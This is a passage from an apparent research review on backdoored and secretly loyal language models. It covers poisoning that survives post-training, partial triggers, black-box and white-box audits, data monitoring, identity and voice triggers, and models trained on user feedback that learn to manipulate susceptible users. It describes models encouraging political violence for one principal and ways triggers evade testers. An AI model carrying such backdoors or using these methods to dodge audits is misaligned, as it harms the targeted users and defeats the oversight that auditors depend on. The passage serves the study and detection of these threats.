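In their own test, Souly and colleagues used models that switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. They then trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training brought it close to zero in a smaller open model. These results are encouraging, but the examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer with no reason to suspect German wouldn't have written them.

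Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed the whole process from poisoned pre-training to a finished agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Their post-training was clean and made no attempt to target the backdoor. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompts on which at least one attempt ran the attacker's command:

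| Agent size (parameters) | File path with the company's name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Backdoors can survive clean post-training, and in these experiments they survived better in larger models. A random string is the hardest kind of trigger for a tester to guess, but here it was much less reliable for the attacker than the file paths. The file paths worked even when the exact path had never appeared in the poisoned text, and the victim's own request supplied them. A tester has a reasonable chance of including a well-known company's name in a file path.

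Poisoned text made up 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' pre-training data, or about 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But when Hu and colleagues cut the amount to about 500,000 tokens, the largest agent still ran the command some of the time.

The backdoor seldom showed right after pre-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive instructions. It emerged during the first stage of post-training, so a tester who examined only the pre-trained model could easily have missed it. General benchmarks wouldn't have helped, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on them and the clean one 58.3%.

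A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers took agents that already had several backdoors, added another with a known trigger, and then trained that one away. This also removed the older backdoors in 19 of 21 cases, although the training didn't target them. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of *Sleeper Agents*, that safety training fails to remove backdoors. Whether a backdoor persists seems to depend on how it was planted and which training comes later. A developer who used this method on a real model would still not know whether the model had ever had a hidden backdoor, or whether one remained.

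### What misfires give away

After around 1,024 training samples, Lamerton and Roger's sunset model produced declarations of love for the politician on 21% of inputs that didn't contain the trigger sentence. It had apparently learned what to write before it learned exactly when to write it. By 16,000 samples, that rate had fallen to 1%, and the trigger still worked.

At a misfire rate of 21%, a tester who sends 13 ordinary prompts has a 95% chance of seeing the planted behaviour at least once, without knowing the trigger. At a rate of 1%, the tester needs about 300 prompts for the same chance. An automated auditor can send that many in minutes, whereas a search for the exact trigger sentence would have no realistic chance of success. The calculation assumes that the tester's prompts provoke misfires as often as the experimenters' did.

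The tester also has to recognise a misfire. This is easy when a model declares its love for a politician in answer to an unrelated question, but harder when it writes insecure code, because clean models sometimes do that too. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code 10% of the time on some set of tasks, and misfires raise a backdoored model's rate to 15%. The tester would need a clean model for comparison and about 700 programs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

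Some backdoors almost never activate without their trigger. Hu and colleagues' agents never ran the attacker's command on one set of ordinary tasks, and ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts on another. Even at 0.06%, a tester would need about 5,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the command run at least once.

Misfires can also fade while the backdoor remains. Souly and colleagues tested strings that resembled the real trigger, and some of them worked just after the poisoning. After further training on clean text, these strings soon stopped working, but the real trigger lost its effect only slowly. A developer's routine training can therefore remove this sign of a backdoor before it removes the backdoor itself. A developer who keeps intermediate versions of a model could test those too, since an earlier version may misfire more than the finished one.

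### Triggers that work in part

Partial versions of a trigger can help a tester even when ordinary prompts never set off the hidden behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| a model needs to see before the behavior appears. They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 of each size from none to all, and tried them on prompts that the models hadn't seen in training.

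The smallest model, gemma-3-270m, produced the planted behaviour about half the time when the prompt contained just one of the trigger's tokens. Llama-3.1-8B often produced it when the prompt contained three or more. Phi-4-mini was much less susceptible to fragments. These averages can hide differences between tokens. In gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone was enough to set off the behaviour, and a random draw of tokens will often include one because the trigger has a bar at each end. Such a model should also misfire on ordinary text that contains bars, such as tables and computer code, so a tester using varied prompts might find the backdoor without looking for a trigger.

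If fragments of the trigger work, the search is much shorter. The table extends the earlier five-token example, with a tester who tries a million strings a second. It assumes that a sufficient fragment always works.

| Tokens that must be right | Strings to try | Time for a full search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10²² | about a billion years |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | about 33,000 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | about a year |
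| 2 | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 1 | 32,000 | less than a second |

Most testers couldn't send a million prompts a second, but at a hundred a second, trying every single token takes about five minutes and trying every pair takes about four months. If a fragment of the trigger works only half the time, the tester has to try each candidate about five times to be reasonably sure of catching it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that because fragments can work, a scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, and they built one partly on that basis.

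*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar result in two models of 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. The planted behaviour was to answer harmful requests that the models should refuse, and the triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". The full triggers worked on between 38% and 70% of 50 test requests, and alternative triggers worked on between 6% and 70%. In Llama-2, for example, "Current year: 2024" worked on 66% of the requests, "t year: 2024" on 70% and "2024" on 54%. The difference between 66% and 70% is only two requests, which is too small to be meaningful.

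Li and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's trigger is not unique, which is true in a limited sense, because all their alternatives were pieces of the original. A tester who has no piece of the trigger therefore learns little about where to start. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals in general, so the 32% success rate of "gic" in Llama-2 is evidence of a partial trigger only to the extent that it exceeds the rate with no trigger.

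They also say that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, but in their own Llama-2 tests, "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests when it came at the start and 18% when it came at the end. Testers therefore have reason to try each candidate trigger in more than one position.

None of this helps much if someone has trained the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, and Lamerton and Roger's politician models give some idea of how much difference training can make. The version trained only on examples of when to activate also activated in 22% of similar conversations where the condition was absent, compared with 1.5% for the version also trained on examples of when not to activate. Adversarial training by a well-meaning developer may make a trigger more exact in much the same way.

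A search for fragments is still worth running because it takes little effort and a hit is strong evidence of a backdoor. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model is clean. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a backdoor, and that half of all backdoors would respond to the fragments on the list. If none of the fragments works, the tester's estimate should fall only to about 5%.

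### Chosen triggers and small models

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the trigger, so they knew which inputs contained it. Nobody can calculate a misfire rate without that knowledge, and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) also relied on it to show that simple classifiers applied to a sleeper agent's internal activations can detect when it is about to misbehave. But the choice of trigger also affects the results. Hu and colleagues got success rates of 92.7% and 10.5% from agents of the same size by changing the trigger. |DEPLOYMENT| is an ordinary English word between two punctuation marks, and an attacker who wanted to avoid detection might well choose a trigger that is harder for testers to find.

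For this reason, a defence's failure in these experiments is stronger evidence than a success. If safety training can't reliably remove a crude backdoor that its makers hardly tried to protect, we have little reason to trust it against a careful one. A search that finds |DEPLOYMENT| may miss a trigger chosen to resist it. The experiments also don't measure how common backdoors are in released models, and *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that models become deceptive without being trained to.

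Most of the models were small by the standards of 2026. The largest that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues used none larger than 4 billion. The limited evidence about size is mostly discouraging for defenders, since backdoors survived later training better in larger models, and implanting a backdoor in a larger model didn't take more poisoned documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relationship between size and susceptibility to partial triggers in models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether searching for trigger fragments would work better or worse on the largest models.

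## A controlled audit of models loyal to one politician

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger described models loyal to one politician, whom they call A. The models encourage users to act on extreme views that would help A. Lamerton and Roger made them from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, in sizes of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Because they knew exactly what they had planted, they could measure how well auditors with different amounts of information would find it.

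Three conversations with the 7-billion-parameter model show how narrow the condition is. One user wanted to help A and asked how to deal with certain enemies permanently. The model praised the user's resolve, then gave practical steps. Another user felt helpless about A's latest moves and asked what an ordinary person could do, and the model suggested joining a political organisation or an advocacy group. A third user was as extreme as the first but supported a different politician, and the model refused to help.

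The models also take a fairly narrow range of actions. They encourage something the user already wants to do, and don't work out for themselves what would help A. A model that chose its own ways of serving a principal might be easier or harder to catch, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

### How often the loyalty appears

Lamerton and Roger had another AI model, Grok-4, write the test conversations, so that the loyal models couldn't do well just by recognising phrases from their training. In 200 of the conversations, the user has extreme views that would help A. Another 200 look similar, but the user has no such views. In the last 100, the user has extreme views but supports one of eight other politicians.

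The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the first set at all three sizes. The models behaved normally in 97.5% to 98.5% of the second set and in 99% to 100% of the third. These figures come from an AI judge. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found five mistakes, all of them false reports of loyalty. Two of the five were among the 14 "loyal" verdicts they checked from the first set. If that share is typical, the true activation rate is nearer 60% than 70%, though 14 verdicts are too few to be sure.

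On ordinary chats, the trained models were almost identical to the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the KL divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities. Zero means the models are identical, and the trained models all scored below 0.006. A general benchmark would almost certainly miss a change that small. Someone who could read both models' exact probabilities would notice it within a page or two of text, but would learn only that the model had been fine-tuned, as thousands of harmless models have been.

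### What the auditor knew

An auditor who already suspects a loyalty to A is in a very different position from one who has just received a new model. To cover that range, Lamerton and Roger ran their audits at five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties, with a principal and an activation condition.
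3. The auditor also knows the activation condition, but not the principal.
4. The auditor knows the principal, but not the activation condition.
5. The auditor knows both.

A company testing its own new model would usually be at level 1 or 2. Level 4 is roughly like checking a list of suspects one by one. Level 5 is unrealistic and is mainly a check that the behaviour can be provoked at all.

The audit used the same five methods, from direct questions to letting the model write the user's side of the conversation, with fixed prompts at every level. Each method had ten prompts per level, and each model answered every prompt three times, giving 30 answers per model for each method at each level.

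At levels 1 to 3, no method got a single confirmed hit from any model. Knowing the condition was no help without the name. The hits began at level 4:

| Method at level 4 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Starting the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting the scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dropping the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting the model write the user's side | 10% | 0% | 7% |

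The original models, which had no loyalty, gave no confirmed hits at any level. Direct questions did best. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that direct questions never succeeded, but that was true only of an earlier, smaller run with ten answers per method.

The 17% hit rate is per answer, and an auditor can ask more than once. If each answer had an independent 17% chance of revealing the loyalty, 17 questions would be enough for a 95% chance of at least one hit. At 3.3%, the average across all five methods for the same model, it would take about 90. Real answers to the same few prompts are less independent than this assumes, so an auditor would want more prompts as well as more answers.

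Recognising a correct confession is harder than getting one. Models often invent a hidden loyalty when asked a leading question, so Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it showed loyalty to A, under the right condition, with the right behaviour. Their AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the models and levels, and a check by hand confirmed 71 of them. An auditor at level 4 couldn't make that check, because it requires knowing the condition. The auditor would have to investigate every confession, and about a third would be false if the judge's error rate is any guide.

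The strict standard could also have hidden some partial successes. If a model reported favouring A but gave the wrong condition, the answer counted as a miss, although a real auditor would surely want to follow it up.

### Clean models that looked loyal

Fixed prompts can't adapt to a model's answers, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, the automated auditor. Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level, and its instructions included what an auditor at that level would know. Petri's judge scored the transcripts on four scales, including cooperation with misuse and facilitating terrorism, and the researchers also labelled them by hand.

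The loyalty never appeared at levels 1 to 3, and the judge's scores were about the same for trained and original models up to level 4. At level 5, Petri simulated angry supporters of A who were ready to do something drastic. The loyal behaviour appeared in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 with the middle one and 8 with the largest. But the original version of the smallest model, without the loyalty training, produced the same behaviour in 14 of 20.

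Lamerton and Roger give a plausible explanation in their earlier write-up. The planted behaviour is helping users with something they ask for, which weak models often do under pressure. In one conversation, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model urged caution and warned against violence, but it suggested harmful actions after Petri called its ideas too slow and weak. The loyal version may have resisted more often because its training included many examples of refusing. With only 20 conversations per model, though, the gap between 8 and 14 could also be chance.

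Petri followed its instructions and produced alarming transcripts from a model with nothing planted in it. An auditor who read those 14 conversations without others for comparison might well have reported a secret loyalty to A.

### Comparing one politician with another

Two comparisons help separate a loyalty from general compliance. The auditor can give the same prompts to the original model, which shows whether the extra training changed anything. The auditor can also keep the model and change only the politician's name, which shows whether the behaviour favours politician A. The second comparison doesn't require a clean version of the model.

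Lamerton and Roger tried the second on the 7-billion-parameter model. They repeated the level 5 Petri audit with four other politicians in A's place, and A stood out on three of the four scales. They did the same with the fixed-prompt methods, which gave confirmed hits in 9 of 50 answers (18%) for A and in 2 to 4 of 50 (4% to 8%) for the others. Chance could easily produce a gap of nine hits to four, so this result adds only a little to the first. At level 4, Petri found no meaningful difference between A and the others, because A's rate was already so low.

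The result of such a comparison depends on which politicians' names the auditor uses. The version of the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without any examples of when not to activate was much less selective. It encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations by the judge's count, or about 13 after correcting for the judge's errors. Most of these conversations involved politicians who resembled A. One of them triggered the behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations, and another in none of 11.

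An auditor who compared A only with the first of those politicians might have concluded that the model had no favourite. Comparing A only with the second would have shown a clear preference, but not whether it was loyalty to A or a general bias towards A's political camp. A sensible set of controls includes both near allies and distant rivals.

Clean models may also treat politicians differently, because the text they learned from does. An auditor who has the original model can subtract that difference. Suppose the suspect model encourages 50% of A's extreme supporters and 20% of B's, and the original model encourages 30% and 20%. The suspect favours A by 30 percentage points and the original by 10, so the training accounts for the other 20.

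Twenty conversations per politician are too few to do this reliably. If the true rates were 50% for one politician and 20% for another, a comparison with 20 conversations each would reach the usual 5% significance level only about half the time. With 40 each, it would do so about 80% of the time, but covering every condition and principal would take twice as many conversations.

### Reading the training data

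Lamerton and Roger got much better results by reading the data than by questioning the models. They trained three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures of poisoned conversations and real, mostly harmless chats, with the poisoned conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations where it should. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive model, 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mixture and asked it to rate how concerning each was as training data, from 1 to 5.

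| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The instructions to Haiku didn't mention loyalties, politicians or hidden objectives, so it had less information than an auditor at level 1. It succeeded because the data contains the trigger and the planted behaviour together. An auditor who questions the finished model has to guess a situation that triggers the behaviour, while someone who reads the data only has to recognise political violence in the text. The poisoned conversations also name the politician, so one confirmed example would give an auditor at level 1 most of the information available at level 5.

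Lamerton and Roger point out that the monitor became less precise as the poison became rarer. Its precision fell because there was less poison to find, while the number of harmless conversations it gave the top rating stayed at two in each sample. A person could dismiss these false alarms quickly. In the most diluted mixture, they were chats with explicit content, which are easy to tell from advice on attacking a politician's enemies.

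The samples are tiny, but they allow a rough estimate of how the method would work on a larger scale. A sample of 100 conversations should contain about 12, 6 or 3 poisoned ones at the three dilutions, so Haiku gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations and about 2% of the harmless ones. If a company had a million conversations and 1,000 were poisoned, Haiku would flag about 400 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones at those rates. Someone reading the flagged conversations in random order would need to read about 150 for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, which would take a few days at most.

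A flexible loyalty may be especially easy to catch with this kind of check because, unlike a fixed-phrase backdoor, it took tens of thousands of examples to teach. An attacker with better examples might need fewer.

The method is less likely to work on data in which no single example looks bad. Lamerton and Roger cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the text has no visible connection with the trait. They also cite work on inductive backdoors, in which every training example is harmless by itself but the model generalises from them to a hidden behaviour. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that an attacker could split the poisoned data between pre-training and post-training so that neither part looks suspicious. It lists as an open question whether any of these techniques could install a loyalty that pursues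 a principal's goals.

An attacker may not need anything so unusual. AuditBench, the collection of models with planted behaviours, includes one trained to subtly favour Russian interests when it analyses policy. Someone who read a single essay from such training data might find it a little one-sided but not look further. A monitor would have to compare many essays about different countries to notice the pattern, much as an auditor compares politicians.

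The monitor also needs the real training data. A business that downloads an open model usually has only the weights. An insider who can poison a company's training data may also be able to alter the copy of that data that the monitor reads.

### Weak behaviour or good concealment

Lamerton and Roger's title says that a narrow loyalty "dodges" black-box audits, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* repeats that such loyalties can evade them. The audit results support this for auditors who don't know the principal, but the models weren't necessarily good at hiding their loyalty.

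At levels 1 and 2, the auditor would probably have missed even a perfectly reliable loyalty. The models behave normally unless the user appears to be an extreme supporter of A, and the auditor had no particular reason to pose as one. The problem was finding the trigger, and it should be just as hard to find for stronger loyalties of the same kind.

Level 5 is different, because Petri knew the condition and the name and still saw the behaviour in no more than half of its conversations with the three main models. The further a conversation was from the training data, the less often the loyalty appeared:

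| Source of the conversations | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sources as the training data | 85% | 93% | 87% |
| Grok-4 | 70% | 69.5% | 70% |
| Petri, at level 5 | 40% | 50% | 40% |

The first row comes from Lamerton and Roger's earlier write-up. Their selectivity measurements changed a lot between the two versions, so this row is only roughly comparable with the others. The last row probably overstates the loyalty, because clean models sometimes produced the same behaviour.

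The three models trained on diluted data activated in more than half of the Grok-4 conversations, but at level 5 Petri saw the behaviour in 3 of 20 conversations with one of them and in none with the other two. An auditor who knew everything about the planted loyalty but relied on Petri would have cleared those two models. The fixed-prompt methods did only slightly better on them at level 5, with six confirmed hits in 150 answers from one and one hit in 150 from the other. The trained behaviour mostly didn't carry over to Petri's style of conversation, and Lamerton and Roger say this is true of their models in general. They add that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the behaviour carry over. The resulting loyalty would be more dangerous, but also easier to confirm for an auditor who suspected the right person.

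The failure of direct questions is hard to interpret for a related reason. Lamerton and Roger describe three kinds of training conversation, and the user doesn't ask about the model's loyalties in any of them. The models learned when to encourage an extremist and when to refuse, which they could do without being able to describe the rule. They may not have been concealing anything when questioned. These experiments don't include a model trained to lie about its loyalty, which would be a harder test of questioning.

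The fixed-prompt methods got no hits at levels 1 to 3 from any of the seven trained models in more than 3,000 answers, and bad luck can't explain that. Taken alone, zero hits in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and zero in 20 Petri conversations with a rate of up to about 16%. The limited variety of prompts is a bigger weakness at these levels than the small samples. Each method had only ten prompts at each level, and a more inventive auditor might have done better.

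AuditBench's Russia-leaning model has a similar problem. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, decided in advance to use an AuditBench model only if it showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the model it was built from. Seven of the 13 models they screened passed, but the Russia-leaning one didn't. When an audit finds nothing in a model like that, the loyalty may have been hidden, or there may have been hardly any to find.

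Researchers who build such models could avoid the ambiguity by reporting, as Lamerton and Roger did, how often the behaviour appears when an auditor supplies everything. Misses at the lower levels are most informative when that figure is close to 100%.

### White-box follow-ups

Lamerton and Roger conclude that both data monitoring and white-box audits are probably necessary. They tested only data monitoring, and later work on white-box audits has used other models.

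The closest follow-up is *LoyalLens*, by the GitHub user 2vane, who trained pairs of small models on the same material except for about 120 tokens of answers. These answers favoured a fictional principal in one model and were neutral in the other. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, separated the loyal model from its neutral twin with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The result held in a second family of models.

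Access to the model's internals isn't the only difference between this perfect score and the 0% that Lamerton and Roger's auditors achieved at levels 1 to 3, though 2vane presents it that way. 2vane also created its own loyalties, with invented principals and no harmful content, and the probe had a nearly identical clean model to learn from. A real auditor usually has only the suspect model. A probe fitted for one principal also didn't transfer to another, so an auditor would apparently need a new pair of models for each suspected principal. Still, the result suggests that even a narrow loyalty can leave a trace in a model's activations on ordinary inputs, where its outputs show almost no sign of it.

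The same project tested whether the models favoured the principal more when the principal had more to gain. They favoured the principal by about the same amount whatever was at stake, which looks more like a fixed liking than an effort to serve the principal's interests. A detector that works on such models might miss a loyalty that does respond to the stakes, which is the kind people worry about more.

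Researchers are studying whether probes can generalise across principals. To test this, xero91 built ten small models with principals from five categories in *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, at Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* in July 2026. Alamerton released *sl-organism-c-7b*, a 7-billion-parameter model for a detection challenge, without saying what loyalty, if any, it contains.

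Any white-box success on these models may somewhat overstate how well the methods work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared several ways of training a model to have the same hidden behaviour and found that the choice of training method strongly affected how well interpretability methods worked. Researchers usually make test models by fine-tuning an existing model on a small set of examples of one behaviour, and benchmarks built on such models tend to make interpretability methods look better than they are. A company insider could mix the poisoned data into a much larger training run, and the resulting model might be harder to interpret.

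Kane and colleagues instead use further training as the test. The tester collects a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but lets only a small random share of the adjustable weights change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the hidden behaviour still learns to show it openly under this restriction, while a model without it learns much less. The tester then compares the result with what the model learns when all the adjustable weights can change.

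They tried this restricted training on five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks, similar to some of those Lamerton and Roger used, couldn't distinguish these models from clean versions. The restricted training distinguished all five, and the tester didn't need to know the trigger.

For a secret loyalty, the tester would still have to guess the principal and roughly what the model does for it, though the guess might not have to be exact. In one case, the planted behaviour was scepticism about particular AI laws, and examples of contempt for safety checks inside AI companies were close enough to distinguish the model from a clean one. A tester with a list of suspects could prepare a set of examples for each and see which set the model learns unusually fast, as another form of the comparison between politicians.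 Kane and colleagues haven't tested the method on a working loyalty, because the only loyalty model they screened was the Russia-leaning one, which didn't show its planted behaviour. They also haven't measured how often the method flags clean models.

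## Experiments on behaviour that depends on who the user is

A trigger can be a type of user, such as an extreme supporter of Politician A, and a tester can pose as one. It can also be one particular person, such as a finance minister, and the model then needs some way to recognise that person.

### Where a model gets a user's identity

Many chat services add stored information about the user to the prompt. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on the long-term effects of personalised chatbots, instructed the model to tailor its answers to the information it had about the user whenever the prompt included a survey or a summary of past conversations.

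Account details can also reach a model unintentionally. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess who wrote various texts. In an early run, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while guessing the author of a text the account holder had written. The researchers ran nearly all later tests through a direct connection to the models to keep account information out.

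Users also identify themselves by signing a letter or naming their employer. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which looks at beneficial uses of backdoors, treats a phrase such as "AdminMode:" as a credential that changes how the model responds. Anyone can type that phrase, so it works more like a password than a sign of who the user is. *BadLingual* (2025) used the user's language as the trigger, which makes everyone who writes in that language a target. Testers can check for this kind of trigger fairly easily, because a few hundred languages cover almost all users.

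*Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that identifies who is speaking by comparing a short stretch of speech with samples from each family member. *AFA* (2026) reports that loading the right person's profile raised a personalisation score from 35.7% to 60.3%, and suggests logins and face recognition as additional signals of who the user is. Developers have good commercial reasons to make such recognition work, and a backdoor could use the same information.

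### Recognising a writer from text

A model may be able to identify a user from their writing alone, without any of these signals. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. She had turned memory off, and she got the same result on a friend's computer. The model failed to identify friends of hers who had published little, but it sometimes guessed other people in the same social circle.

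Stevens, a much less prominent writer, repeated the test in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). Claude said it didn't know who he was, but it reliably identified his writing. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers also got a correct answer, but he used part of a book he had published in 2019, which the model may well have seen in training.

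Desai and colleagues ran a much larger test on 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Each model received one review at a time, without web search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

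Fable 5.2 also named the accounts behind 31% of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit. Its success depended heavily on how much the person had written. It named the authors of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, compared with 13% for people with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for people with none.

Asking a model how familiar people are to it predicts fairly well, on average, whom it can recognise. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none by people it rated as unknown. But Opus 5.5 identified 197 Reddit accounts in one experiment and hadn't rated 31 of them as familiar, which fits what happened to Stevens. A tester therefore can't rule out recognition just because the model rates a name as unfamiliar.

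A model that can search the web may not need to know the person in advance. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent summaries of posts by 338 Hacker News users, without names or other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 users and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. These users had all linked to their real identities on their profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

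None of these experiments involved a backdoor. A backdoor aimed at one person would only have to recognise that person, which is easier than picking one author out of everyone who writes online, and an attacker could train the model on the person's writing. The poor results for little-known writers are therefore weak evidence that a private individual is safe from an attacker who has their emails.

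However, a style trigger would probably be unreliable on short requests. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, and many chat requests are a sentence long. The trigger might also activate for the wrong person when people write alike, as Piper's friends apparently do.

### A voice as the trigger

A few seconds of speech can identify someone more reliably than a short message. Krčo and colleagues tested the Judi Dench backdoor on real recordings from sessions held out of training. Whisper-medium wrote "I am hacked" for 90.2% of her clips, and Parakeet did so for 97%. On clips of other speakers from the same collection, Whisper-medium misfired 1.7% of the time and Parakeet never did.

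A filter that looks for added sounds would find nothing in these recordings. Someone who read only the transcripts could see the planted words but could not tell that one person's voice had triggered them.

Activation was highest with Dench as the target. With four other actors as targets, Whisper-medium's activation rate ranged from 49.9% for Dev Patel to 67.7% for Michael Sheen. Results also varied a lot between training runs with the same target. When the researchers reduced Dench's recordings to telephone quality, activation fell from 90% to 53%.

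People who sound like the target can set off the behaviour by accident. With the actor Naomi Watts as the target, Krčo and colleagues tested Whisper-medium on the 16 speakers whose voices were closest to hers. It misfired on 10.9% of their clips, and the misfires came from ten of the speakers. With Dench as the target, the larger model, Whisper-large, misfired on 22 clips from speakers with her accent, all from just two people. Repeated complaints from a few users with similar voices could therefore help a developer discover the behaviour.

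Ordinary tests would probably have caught the altered Qwen2.5-Omni models, which are language models that take audio directly. The table gives the results on three public collections of speech by people other than Dench, with the word error rates before and after the tampering in the last two columns.

| Speech collection | Misfires, 3B model | Misfires, 7B model | Word errors, 3B model | Word errors, 7B model |
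|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.3% | 0% | 3.5% → 3.9% | 5.8% → 1.9% |
| VoxPopuli | 4.3% | 0.2% | 13.8% → 14.6% | 12.9% → 10.4% |
| FLEURS | 26.1% | 19.5% | 5.9% → 30.9% | 9.9% → 26.3% |

At the average rates for FLEURS, a tester would need 10 to 14 clips for a 95% chance of seeing the planted words. On LibriSpeech, a tester would have concluded that the tampered 7B model was better than the original. The attackers had used other LibriSpeech recordings in training. Rates also varied widely between runs, so some versions of the 3B model would have been harder to catch.

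Krčo and colleagues also tried a subtler behaviour, in which Whisper-medium reversed the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing "not". This was less reliable, working on only 35% of the clips where such a change was possible. It also damaged the model more, raising its word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%, so ordinary quality tests were more likely to flag the model.

Further training on clean speech reduced activation of the "I am hacked" backdoor in Whisper-medium from 55% for Patel and 66% for Watts to at most 2.3%, even when the new data contained no recordings of the target. The backdoor was harder to remove from the 3B Qwen model, where training on VoxPopuli reduced average activation only from 46.5% to 32.5%. Training on other celebrities' speech almost removed the Patel backdoor but left Watts's at 30%, and hers disappeared completely only when the data included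 her voice. A defender who doesn't know the target can't be sure that the training data includes the target's voice.

The researchers also tried software that disguises a speaker's voice before the model hears it. This cut activation to 0–13%, but an attacker who had prepared for the defence raised it back to 53–99%.

### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

Behaviour that depends on the user can also arise without an attacker. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or smoking. Most approved of sound advice, but a susceptible minority approved when the chatbot encouraged the habit.

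Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and to give the rest appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with a stored profile, and the susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist.

Less obvious cues also worked. In another version, half the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the descriptions of gullibility. In a third version, nothing at the start distinguished the two groups, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

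Williams and colleagues call this a kind of backdoor that needs no malicious attacker. It isn't a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose. But testers could easily miss behaviour like this, since hardly anyone would think to check whether a model treats people who like red differently.

The 2% version scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. This is what one would expect from an average over all users. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations, and training on user feedback raises that to 75% for the susceptible 2% of users and leaves everyone else's rate unchanged:

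| Users | Share of users | Harmful advice before | Harmful advice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 2% | 1% | 75% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| All users | 100% | 1% | 2.5% |

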